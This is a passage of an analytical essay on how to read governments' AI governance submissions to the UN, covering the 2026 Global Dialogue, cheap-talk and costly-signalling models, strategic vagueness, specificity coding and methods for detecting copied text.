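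On these statements alone, Europe looks worried and the US doesn't, but a researcher with only the two speeches would not have guessed what the US and the EU each decided at home that summer. In June the US president signed an order that set up a classified process for designating the most capable models, and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The EU finalised a 16-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so delaying them doesn't mean neglecting catastrophic risks.

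China's position is harder to isolate because the Geneva record includes statements it shares with others, including one from the G77 and China and another from the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia launched in 2024. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in either of these statements, or in those by Türkiye and Japan. The statements by the EU, Australia and Uruguay all tied AI to international human rights law.

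Japan and Uruguay don't fit the expectation that rich countries stress rights and poorer ones leave them out. The scholars found that one theme, universal access to AI together with the ability to govern it, recurred across the statements. They found very little about which forum should deal with risks to peace and security. This is some evidence that governments did not come to Geneva to discuss catastrophe. But it concerns where to act, and a government could consider the danger serious and still think the UN is the wrong place to handle it.

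Some governments did propose safety measures. Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that this could include shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, incident reports in compatible formats and ways of evaluating AI in several languages. Costa Rica made the case in the session on safe AI, according to the machine transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. None of this mentions catastrophe, but a common system for reporting incidents would be useful if a dangerous model began to misbehave in several countries at once. It would also help a small country's companies sell abroad. Coding the proposal as only "risk" or only "development" would therefore miss one of these uses.

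The same difficulty came up in September, when Pakistan told the General Assembly that it supported pacing the most advanced AI but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

Timing may also explain some of the differences between the forms and the speeches. The UN's new scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July, two months after the form closed and five days before the speeches. The report warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. If such warnings change governments' minds, their Geneva speeches should show more concern than their April forms. Comparing each government's form with its speech would test this, after allowing for the different audience.

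### The co-chairs' summary

After the meeting the two co-chairs published a summary with four "areas of emerging convergence". In the version reproduced by the UN Innovation Network, they are, in brief:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access
- divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation
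- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so cooperation should promote inclusive and interoperable approaches

The word "risks" appears once in the four points and "safety" doesn't appear at all. This is surprising, because one session was on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". That session also covered interoperability, which is the only one of its topics in the list. The sessions on opportunities, on divides and on human rights each have a matching point.

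Delegations may have had more to say about safety than the co-chairs' list suggests. The co-chairs were listing points of agreement, which they chose on their own authority because the Dialogue doesn't negotiate a text. A subject could be missing because delegations didn't care about it or because they disagreed about it, and disagreement is quite plausible here. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes governments and companies as lacking consensus on the risks, the safeguards those risks require and who should set them. Capacity-building is much easier to agree on. Hardly any delegation would oppose training regulators in poorer countries, although some might refuse to pay for it.

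### Two readings of the result

One way to read the ranking is that governments care less about catastrophe than other people do, and there is a decent argument for this. A truly frightened government could easily have used one of its four ticks to show it, since there were only six other themes to choose from, and question 11 gave it another chance. The American speech also can't be explained as a request for help. By the scientific panel's figures, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so it didn't need UN training, yet it still chose to talk about growth.

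The other reading is that governments answered a question about what they need from the UN. The Dialogue can't bind anybody, and Chatham House notes that its work cannot constrain the United States or China. The UN can provide training, advice and perhaps money, so a government that wanted something from it would sensibly ask for those. In Geneva the Secretary-General announced a network for AI capacity-building and pressed for a Global Fund for AI, along with a pledge on child safety and an initiative on AI's environmental footprint, and none of the four was about catastrophic risk.

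This second reading also explains why governments differed from everyone else. UN capacity-building mostly goes to ministries and regulators. A charity or software company may approve of it but would rarely be among the first to receive it.

The difference is unlikely to have arisen because government replies came mainly from poorer countries and the others mainly from rich ones. Africa and Asia have 101 UN members between them. Even if all 101 governments replied once each, and no other government did, at least 665 of the other 1,431 submissions (about 46 per cent) must have come from these regions for them to supply half of the total. That share includes replies from rich countries such as Japan, and the split within each type of organisation could be different. But charities and companies in these regions strongly influenced the other groups' results, and most of those groups still put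 safety first.

The governments' role is therefore the likelier source of the difference, and the two readings differ on its effect. Officials may worry less about catastrophe than campaigners do, or they may worry as much but see the UN as a source of training.

The headline helps little in choosing between the two readings. Suppose the UN had a 90 per cent chance of reporting what it did if governments cared less about catastrophe, and an 80 per cent chance if they cared as much as anyone else but were asking for what they needed. A reader who first thought the two readings equally likely should then give the first a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. The numbers are guesses, but any guesses that make the headline nearly as likely under both readings will barely change the reader's view.

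### Evidence that would separate them

The easiest evidence to get is already on the UN's website. Some governments probably ticked fewer than the four themes allowed. If one of them ticked only capacity-building and open source, the limit doesn't explain why it left out safety. Many such cases would support the first reading, that governments were indifferent to safety. That reading would be weaker if nearly all the governments that left out safety had used all four ticks, because adding safety would have meant dropping another theme.

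If the second reading is right, priorities should also differ by wealth. Governments that expect no help from the UN should put safety above capacity-building, and those that do expect help should do the reverse. If Germany and Norway also put capacity-building first, need can't be the only reason governments chose it. But a donor might tick the theme because it plans to pay for the training, which "active engagement by your entity" would cover. The 300-word explanations under question 10 should show whether a government was writing as a donor or as a recipient.

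A third source is the same governments' answers to other questions. Several states told the 2025 consultation on military AI that they feared the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If those states did not tick safety a year later, the question's wording explains this better than a loss of interest does. This comparison only works for governments that responded to both consultations, which will be a small and mostly wealthy group.

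The best evidence would come from asking every government both which AI risks worry it most and what it wants from the UN, then comparing its two answers. The organisers could do this on the form for written submissions that the UN opens before each Dialogue, the second of which takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Putting one question to a randomly chosen half of the governments and the other question to the rest would work less well. With 20 governments in each half, chance alone would often produce gaps of 15 percentage points or more, so only a very large effect would stand out.

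Organisers who wanted to measure salience could also give each government 100 points to divide among the themes. A split of 60 for capacity-building and 5 for safety would show their relative priority, which ticking both would not. It still wouldn't show how dangerous the government believes AI is, and no foreign ministry is likely to put a probability of catastrophe on a UN form. A researcher could ask officials for one anonymously, but the answers would be the officials' opinions, not their governments'.

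## Why might a government write something vague or insincere?

A government can write almost anything on a consultation form, because the form takes little effort to fill in and binds nobody. Economists call such a message *cheap talk*, though it can still be informative. A government that wants the same outcome as its readers has no reason to mislead them, while readers whose aims conflict completely with the government's should ignore what it writes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between.

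### How much a costless message can convey

Let θ be a government's true concern about catastrophic risk, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The government knows θ, but its reader, for example a UN official deciding how much of a programme to devote to safety, does not. The official chooses a level y and wants it to equal θ. The government wants the official to think it slightly more worried than it is, perhaps because donors are paying for safety work, so its ideal level is θ + b, where b is a bias known to both sides. The official loses (y − θ)² and the government loses (y − θ − b)², so a large miss is much worse than a small one.

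Exact reports can't stay informative under these conditions. If b = 0.05 and the official believes any number, a government at 0.40 can write 0.45 and get exactly what it wants. Every other government does the same, so the official learns to subtract 0.05. The governments then start adding 0.10, and this continues until the official can learn nothing from the numbers.

A government with a reason to exaggerate may still be honest if it can only report in coarse categories. If the only messages are "low", "medium" and "high", it can't exaggerate by a little. It has to claim the next category up, which may push the official further above the government's target than an honest message would leave the official below it.

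To find where the categories divide, call the cut-points a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. An official who hears the message for one category knows only that θ lies between its two ends, and the best response is the midpoint. A government exactly on a cut-point must be indifferent between the categories on either side, since otherwise governments close to the cut would switch. Its ideal level, a_i + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

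a_i + b = ½ [ (a_{i−1} + a_i)/2 + (a_i + a_{i+1})/2 ]

which rearranges to

a_{i+1} − a_i = (a_i − a_{i−1}) + 4b

Each category is wider than the one below it by 4b. Adding up the widths gives a_i = i·a₁ + 2b·i(i − 1). The last cut-point must equal 1, so a₁ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1), and substituting this gives

a_i = i/N + 2b·i(i − N)

The lowest category must have a positive width, which requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1. With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. The cuts fall at 0.133 and 0.467, and the official responds to the three messages with 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. The government at 0.40 would like 0.45. If it honestly reports "medium", it gets 0.300, which is 0.15 too low. If it claims "high", it gets 0.733, which is 0.28 too high, so it reports honestly.

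| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cut-points | Typical error of the official's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, a formula that Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, derives for teaching. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the official learns no more than if the government had left the form blank. (Crawford and Sobel's proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem itself stands.)

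The top category is the widest, so if a government has a reason to exaggerate, a claim of little concern is more informative than a claim of great concern. The reverse is true if the government wants to look less worried than it is, perhaps to protect its AI companies. With a bias of 0.05, the cuts then move to 0.533 and 0.867, and the narrowest category holds the most worried governments. A reader who doesn't know which way a government is biased can't tell which of its statements to trust more.

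The government's bias also hurts the government itself. Its average loss equals the official's average loss plus b². When b = 0.05, the government loses about seven times what it would lose if it could prove its exact level of concern.

Even if the bias is small, submissions may convey no information. There is always a possible "babbling" outcome, in which governments write at random, officials ignore them, and neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) adds that the messages are conventions, and that the names of football teams would work as well. Diplomatic phrases are a little like this. "Deep concern" means whatever diplomats habitually use it to mean, so a researcher has to learn the usage before scoring the words.

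### What the model leaves out

The model has one issue, one reader and one round of talk. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture, also called *Cheap Talk*, covers what changes when economists relax these assumptions.

A government's statements can be more credible when they cover more than one issue. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) models a state that makes threats over two issues and shows that a costless statement can be informative if it admits that one of them is minor. The paper opens with Kennedy telling Khrushchev in 1961, "We are not now talking about Laos", a concession that made his stand on Berlin more believable. In Trager's worked example, the other side initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the state would fight over the first issue. It becomes certain of this if the state says that only that issue matters. If the state claims that both matter, the other side's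 belief that it would fight for both rises only from 36 to 69 per cent, because states that care about neither also make that claim.

Trager writes about war, so the numbers don't apply to a UN form, but the reasoning is relevant to how governments state their priorities. A government that calls capacity-building urgent and admits that safety can wait makes a concession that a government calling everything a priority does not.

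Donors, rivals, investors and allies can all read a published submission, which can make it either more or less informative. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who wants to exaggerate to one listener and play down to another may end up telling the truth in public. For example, a government might want a donor to think its AI risks are serious and an investor to think they are small, and these incentives could roughly cancel. But if one reader's aims are very different from the government's, a public message may convey nothing, even to readers whom the government would have told the truth in private. This is a reason to expect published submissions to be less informative than confidential conversations.

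The model also assumes that the reader knows b and that the government knows θ. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI risk, because researchers have to guess each government's motives and some governments have probably never formed a view of the risk.

### Motives in AI submissions

The most obvious motive is the hope of getting money and technology, which can give a government reason to sound either less or more worried about AI. A government that wants a computing centre will stress its lack of computers and may avoid language that richer countries could use to justify restricting exports. Pakistan's warning that pacing AI could become "gatekeeping" fits this pattern. If a donor offers money for safety institutes instead, the same government has a reason to sound more worried.

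Some governments want to supply the technology or host the institutions. Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub at the General Assembly so that no country would miss the basic benefits of AI. Lee may well believe in the idea, but such a proposal also benefits a country with a large technology industry. A ministry that expects domestic companies to bear the cost of strict rules has a reason to play down catastrophic risk. However, if its officials had heard more from companies than from safety researchers, they could sincerely write much the same submission.

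Loyalty to a bloc pulls a text towards a common line, whatever the government's own opinion. A member of the G77 that writes separately knows that its partners will compare its text with the joint one, so it may leave out a worry that they don't share or repeat a demand that it cares little about. Trying to please a host or an ally has a similar effect, but the line changes with the host. Britain made safety the theme of its 2023 summit, so a government that wanted British goodwill had a reason to talk about safety that year. Comparing the texts that one government sent to different hosts would show how much of its emphasis stays the same.

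Before negotiations, a government may also want to keep its options open. It will struggle to get binding rules if it writes that it would accept voluntary ones, but if it demands binding rules, a later compromise will look like a defeat. It can write something vague that commits it to neither kind of rule, or demand more than it wants so that it has something to concede.

Many submissions are probably vague for a more mundane reason. An attaché working alone with a few hours and no instructions will write something general or reuse wording that the ministry has already approved. The 300-word limit on the UN's 2026 form is a weaker explanation, because Global South Alliance (2026), a civil-society coalition answering under the same limit, asked for agreed "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that all countries would treat as unacceptable.

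These motives differ in how much they limit what we can learn from a submission. A government that expects a large grant has a large b in the model, and its submission may then convey nothing about the subject of the grant. The submission could still be informative about subjects on which no money depends.

### Strategic vagueness

*Strategic vagueness* is imprecision that a speaker chooses because a clear statement would have disadvantages. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, Kenneth Shepsle (1972) modelled an ambiguous election platform as a lottery, a set of probabilities over precise platforms, and asked when candidates would do better to offer voters the lottery than a definite position.

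A government can use vague wording to please people who want opposite things. Suppose it promises "appropriate measures" on dangerous AI, and readers think this is equally likely to mean strict limits or a voluntary code. A campaigner who values strict limits at 10, a moderate compromise at 8 and a voluntary code at 0 would value the promise at 5, and so would prefer the compromise. If the campaigner valued the compromise at only 2, they would prefer the vague promise. So would a company that values a voluntary code at 10, the compromise at 2 and strict limits at 0. Vagueness therefore helps a government when the people it wants to please would rather take a chance on getting what they want than accept a compromise.

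*Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) distinguishes vagueness from giving little information. "Over six feet" leaves out a person's exact height but has a clear cutoff, while "tall" does not. By this definition, Crawford and Sobel's messages are coarse but not vague, because the official knows the cutoffs between them. The word "appropriate" is vague because nobody knows where it starts to apply.

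Lipman proves that in standard game theory, a vague vocabulary can't beat a precise one when speaker and listener want the same thing. Since people use vague words constantly anyway, he concludes that the theory is missing something. He suggests two explanations that suit AI policy well. The first is that people can't foresee every circumstance and don't want to be bound later by their own wording, which is why contracts use terms such as "with all due speed". A ministry writing about technology that changes every few months has the same problem. The second is that people speak vaguely because their views are vague to begin with.

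Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, go further, arguing that vague words can tell a listener more than precise ones. A ministry whose advisers think the risk is probably modest but possibly grave might tell readers more by writing "could be serious" than by giving a threshold that half of those advisers would dispute. Lipman objects that the ministry could report its probabilities directly, so the argument holds only if doing so is difficult. It is difficult for most foreign ministries, so Égré and Spector's account is plausible here, though this doesn't settle the theoretical dispute.

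Diplomats use the term *constructive ambiguity* for wording that each side can read in its own way. The standard example is the Security Council's resolution 242 of 1967, which called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text omits "the" before "territories", and governments have argued ever since about whether it means all of them. Such ambiguity lets rivals sign the same text. It explains vagueness in a joint submission or a summit declaration better than in a government's own reply, where only its ministries have to agree.

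### Telling vagueness from ignorance

A useful check is whether the same government is precise elsewhere. If a submission gives figures, dates and budgets for computing centres but only general phrases on catastrophic risk, a lack of drafting skill evidently doesn't explain the vagueness about risk.

A submission might make twelve commitments on capacity-building, nine of them specific, and five on risk, none of them specific. If the nine specific commitments were spread at random among the seventeen, none would fall under risk less than 1 per cent of the time. The vagueness therefore probably depends on the subject, and general carelessness is unlikely to explain it. It could still come from ignorance, because a telecommunications ministry may know a lot about data centres and nothing about pathogens.

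Comparing a government's statements over time helps show whether it is being vague by choice. If it was specific about risk in 2024, became vague just before a negotiation and was specific again afterwards, it had the knowledge all along. If it has never written a precise sentence about catastrophic risk in its submissions, national strategies or laws, ignorance or indifference is the simpler explanation.

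### Measuring vagueness

The simplest way to measure vagueness is to count hedges such as "may", "possibly" and "as appropriate", but this does not distinguish caution about facts from caution about commitments. In the 2025 United Nations report on military AI, for example, states express the fear that AI "could" help spread weapons of mass destruction. That is a forecast, and a program that subtracted points for "could" would penalise the governments most willing to discuss catastrophe.

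Modal verbs can mislead in a similar way. According to the report's summary, states stressed that AI "must not" help anyone make biological weapons and "should" serve peaceful purposes. The stronger verb reflects the fact that treaties already ban biological weapons, while no treaty requires AI to be peaceful. It doesn't show that states care more about preventing biological weapons than about keeping AI peaceful.

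A specificity classifier is a program that learns from hand-labelled examples to separate concrete statements from general ones. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used one to measure how companies write about climate change. They started from ClimateBERT, a language model that had trained on about two million paragraphs about the climate, and applied it to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. For each report they calculated

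cheap talk index = non-specific climate commitments / all climate commitments

Under their labelling rule, quoted in the pensions magazine IPE, a paragraph is specific if it has "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". A company scores 0.7 if seven of its ten climate commitments are general.

Bingler and colleagues found that companies with higher scores on the index increased their total emissions more in 2017–2020, though they found no such relation over the whole period from 2010. Companies that publicly supported a well-known set of disclosure recommendations had slightly more cheap talk. Companies that investors had targeted for pressure through the Climate Action 100+ initiative scored about 4 to 6 percentage points lower. Bad environmental news also predicted more cheap talk, which suggests that some companies used general promises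 to repair their reputations. These are correlations, so they don't prove that pressure made companies more specific.

*Unpacking banks' response to societal expectations* (Löfgren, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) uses text analysis to examine how European banks discuss climate change. Governments' AI submissions would be harder to study this way, because the classifier was trained on corporate English, a consultation yields dozens of texts rather than thousands, and there is no measure like tonnes of carbon to check the scores against. With 31 replies, two people coding carefully by hand would probably do better.

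The index's name can also mislead. In game theory every submission is cheap talk, even one full of figures, because a government can type a false figure as easily as a true one. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the coarse messages are true, and the sender can be honest because they are coarse. A high score indicates that a text contains little that anyone could check, but it does not show that the author was lying.

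### Two sentences, coded

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the UN Dialogue in July that all parties should build an "inclusive, open, sustainable, just, secure, and reliable digital intelligence future", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The 2025 report on military AI refers to a commitment by certain nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

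| Question for the coder | Jia's sentence | The nuclear commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | all parties | certain nuclear-armed states |
| What must they do? | build a future with six qualities | keep humans in control and involved |
| What does it cover? | AI in general | actions critical to decisions on nuclear use |
| Is there a number or date? | no | no |
| How many hedges? | none | none |
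| Can a reader describe a breach? | no | yes, software starting a launch by itself |
| Code | non-specific | specific |

Counting hedges gives both sentences the same score. So would a stricter rule that required numbers, such as the one on the website of PRI, an investor network, which describes specific commitments as "numerical and quantifiable". The labelling rule that IPE quotes does separate them, because the nuclear commitment gives details of actions. But that commitment is only loosely "verifiable", because nuclear command systems are secret and outsiders would find a breach hard to detect.

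Another quick test is whether any government would say the opposite. None would ask for an unjust and unreliable future, so a government's call for a just and reliable one is weak evidence of its views. A statement that no government would publicly contradict can still distinguish between them if only some make it. No nuclear power would publicly ask for machines to decide on launches, for example, but only some have committed to keeping that decision with humans.

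Other statements are only partly specific. At the General Assembly, President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. He specified the legal form, so anyone can check whether Türkiye later supports such a treaty, but he did not say what the treaty should prohibit.

Jia was more definite elsewhere in the speech. He said digital sovereignty means that countries may choose their AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". China sells AI products abroad, and Jia presumably had American pressure on buyers in mind. This contrast between vague and definite statements can help a researcher tell strategy from ignorance, but Xinhua only summarised the speech, so the researcher would need the full text. The UN secretariat's wording of the nuclear commitment is also a summary.

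### Costly signals

A statement is better evidence of a government's preferences when it comes with a *costly signal*, an act that a government without the stated preference would be unwilling to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can *sink costs* by bearing a cost up front, such as the expense of mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by creating a penalty for going back on the commitment later, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember.

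A national laboratory for testing dangerous AI models might be worth $25 million to a government that fears catastrophe and $5 million to one that doesn't. Building it might also earn either government a reputation for taking the risk seriously, worth $10 million in grants and influence. If the laboratory costs $30 million, the worried government gains $5 million by building it and the unworried one would lose $15 million, so only the worried one builds. If it costs $12 million, both would build, and building it wouldn't show whether a government was worried. It shows this only if the cost is between $15 million and $35 million.

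*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two further kinds. *Installment costs* fall due later whatever happens, like the laboratory's yearly running costs. *Reducible costs* are paid now, but a government can recover them by keeping its word. A state might pay a deposit into an inspection fund and get it back once it admits inspectors to its AI companies. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made signals more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high. If governments react as his participants did, a token contribution to a UN fund will persuade few of them, but a small refundable deposit might persuade more.

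Signals also differ from commitments, as Martin (2010) points out in *International Institutions*. A signal reveals what a government already wants, while a commitment changes what it will find worth doing later. A binding treaty with inspections could be both.

### Do public statements still constrain?

A statement that is easy to make may still hurt a government if it later does the opposite. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon modelled leaders who face *audience costs*, a political penalty at home, if they back down after a public confrontation. The penalty grows as the confrontation continues, so a leader who stays in it shows the other side their determination in a way that a private message could not.

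The historical evidence for audience costs is weak. Political scientists who searched crises since 1945 found hardly any clear cases, partly because leaders avoid threats that clearly commit them and partly because voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Autocrats can also face such costs where elites can punish them. The domestic penalty for a UN submission must usually be close to zero, since hardly any voters will read it.

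Concern for its reputation among other governments is more likely to keep a government sincere. Trager describes Anne Sartori's argument about 1968, when the United States made clear that it cared less about Czechoslovakia than about Berlin. In her argument, if President Johnson had bluffed over Czechoslovakia and others had found out, they would have been less inclined to believe him about Berlin. A small state that depends on diplomacy may avoid insincere statements for the same reason.

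The algebra also changes when lying carries a penalty, the case that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies. Suppose a government that reports m when the truth is θ loses k(m − θ)², where k measures how much it minds the discrepancy. If the official can decode its reports, raising m slightly brings a gain proportional to b and a loss proportional to k(m − θ). These balance when the government exaggerates by b/k. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, most governments would overstate their concern by about 0.05, and the official could subtract it. Exact reports would become informative again, except near the top of the scale, where the most worried governments run out of room to exaggerate and all write the same thing.

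A government risks embarrassment for an insincere statement only if someone can show that it was insincere. Nobody can prove that a ministry was less than "deeply concerned", but a campaign group can easily point out that a government promised to fund a testing laboratory and didn't. Stop Killer Robots already keeps a public record of which states support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments know this, so they have one more reason to be vague. Researchers, in turn, have a reason to put more weight on specific sentences, because those could embarrass the government later.

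## How much of a submission is copied from somewhere else?

Nobody seems to have measured how much text governments copy into their AI submissions. The nearest evidence comes from trade agreements. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig, 2015) compared 211 agreements and found that the median one takes 69 per cent of its text from a single earlier agreement. Submissions are also written by busy officials who want wording that nobody will object to, so a researcher has to decide what, if anything, a government's copied sentences show about its views.

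### Where the wording comes from

The safest text to copy is *agreed language*, meaning wording that states have already adopted in a resolution or declaration. A diplomat who reuses it probably needs no new clearance from the ministry, and other delegations can hardly object to words they have already accepted. In *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, states resolved "to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The phrase "bridging AI divides" later appeared in the mandate of the 2026 Dialogue.

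Sometimes a whole list reappears in a later document. The 2024 resolution covers only non-military AI and splits the life of an AI system into eleven stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The United Nations report of 2025 on military AI lists the same eleven stages in the same order, in a summary of what states asked for. It is very unlikely that several defence ministries independently put "sale" before "procurement". They may have copied the list from a later resolution, or the secretariat may have changed their wording to match a list it already knew.

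Governments can also copy from statements made on behalf of their regional group. The General Assembly marked the day against racial discrimination on the same morning it adopted the AI resolution, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records Uganda speaking for the African Group, Haiti for the Caribbean Community and Belgium for the EU. In the 2025 military round, nine EU governments replied as well as the EU itself, so a researcher can compare each government's reply with the EU's to see what it kept and what it added.

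Governments also reuse their own wording. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) collects 794 texts by Chinese diplomats at the UN from 2024 and 2025, and the passages it quotes repeatedly refer to China's own resolution on capacity-building. In 2026, about two weeks after Jia Guide's speech in Geneva, China sent a position paper to a UN meeting on cybersecurity. According to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, China demanded that countries choose AI products without having to take sides, which is nearly word for word what Jia had said.

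Some of the wording in submissions also comes from the call for views. The 2025 call was for views on the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI, so respondents who discuss opportunities and then challenges are following instructions. On the 2026 form, a respondent who ticks "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and explains why will naturally repeat the phrase. Before comparing replies, a researcher should delete every word sequence that also occurs in the call.

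Outside sources are the hardest to detect. A campaign group can send a ministry model paragraphs, or a consultant can write the whole reply, without being named in it. The link can be found only by comparing the submission with similar text the outsider published elsewhere. *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a thesis at Duke University, develops a method of this kind for tracing ideas from congressional hearings into American bills. The method would suit the 2025 military annexes, because they print twelve civil-society replies after the governments' replies.

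### The career of one phrase

The American government made "safe, secure and trustworthy" its slogan for AI in 2023. The White House used it in July for the voluntary promises of seven AI companies, and President Biden put it in the title of his executive order on AI of 30 October. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, published the same day, also uses the phrase.

The United States then took this wording to the UN. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called the General Assembly resolution his government had proposed a historic step in fostering "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". Dark Reading's *UN Adopts Resolution for 'Secure, Trustworthy' AI* counts 24 uses of the phrase in the resolution's eight pages. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored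 the text.

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" had changed meaning by the time it reached the resolution. When the American ambassador introduced the resolution, she spoke of the many existential challenges that AI poses. But the resolution defines safe, secure and trustworthy systems as non-military ones that are, among other things, "human-centric", "inclusive" and "sustainable development oriented". Its paragraph on risks starts with setbacks to the UN's development goals, then covers digital divides, discrimination and human rights, and mentions accidents and malicious actors only in its last line.

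The phrase passed from that resolution into the Dialogue's mandate and the 2026 form. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order that the phrase came from. A government that wrote it in 2026 could have taken it from Washington, the G7, the UN or the form itself. Its appearance in a reply is therefore almost no evidence that the government fears catastrophe, and only slightly better evidence that it sympathises with the United States.

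### How a program finds copied text

The first step is to clean the texts. Allee and Elsig converted their treaties to plain text and cut the opening and closing sentences, because the names, places and dates in them would make copied treaties look more different than they are. They also removed most annexes, because tariff schedules describe products in standard terms, which would make unrelated treaties look alike. Cleaning AI submissions would include removing the form's questions and treating "capacity-building" and "capacity building" as the same term.

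Next, the program cuts each text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length. Take two phrases:

- bridge AI divides and promote capacity building in developing countries
- bridge AI divides and promote capacity building for all countries

Each phrase has ten words and so eight three-word sequences, starting with "bridge AI divides" and "AI divides and". The phrases share the first five sequences, up to "promote capacity building", and differ in the other three.

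*Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the two phrases share 5 sequences, and 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 occur in at least one of them, so their similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. The result depends heavily on sequence length.

| Words per sequence | Shared | Distinct in total | Similarity |
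|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Short sequences pick up ordinary English, while long ones miss a copy in which somebody changed every sixth word.

Jaccard similarity also misleads when the texts differ greatly in length. Suppose a delegation fills a 300-word box with a passage copied from a 5,000-word declaration. All 298 of its three-word sequences occur in the declaration, but the declaration has about 4,998, so the similarity is only 0.06. For submissions, it is usually better to measure the share of the shorter text's sequences that occur in the longer one, which here is 100 per cent.

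*Local alignment* handles small edits better. It comes from genetics, where researchers use it to find similar stretches in two strands of DNA. The program finds a short exact match and extends it, adding points for each further match and subtracting points for each mismatch, then keeps the stretch with the highest score. With 3 points for a matching word and 1 off for a mismatch, the score for the two phrases above reaches 21 at "building", falls to 19 over the two words that differ, and rises to 22 at "countries", so the program would report the whole phrase as one passage with edits. With 2 points off for a mismatch, the final score would be 20, so the program would report only the part up to "building".

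The only good way to choose the score above which a match counts as copying is to have people read a sample of matches. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) did this for every bill in the American Congress of 2009–10. The bills had 119,704 distinct sections, which make 7.2 billion pairs. A quick filter cut these to about 1.6 million, and an alignment program, starting from exact matches of ten words, found some 4 million shared passages. Three people then read 3,400 of the longer ones. Only about 16 per cent contained the same policy idea, and the largest group was boilerplate, such as standard clauses that require a report or set up a commission.

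After a second program had removed most of the boilerplate, a threshold score of 1,046 caught 97 per cent of the shared policy ideas. But only 65 per cent of the passages above the threshold were shared policy ideas, and most of the rest were boilerplate that the filter had missed. To improve the filter, Wilkerson and colleagues looked for passages that recurred in 50 or more sections, assuming that such common wording is usually boilerplate. *Text as Policy*, a study of bills in the American states, also checked its algorithm against three tests with known answers.

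The 2025 military round would need much simpler tools. Its 31 national replies make 465 pairs, so a researcher could set a low threshold for matches and read every one. Most of the work would be assembling the texts that governments might have copied from.

### What the large studies found

Wilkerson and colleagues used their method on the American health-care law of 2010, known as Obamacare. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. So shared wording shows that an idea passed between two texts, which can happen without their writers agreeing.

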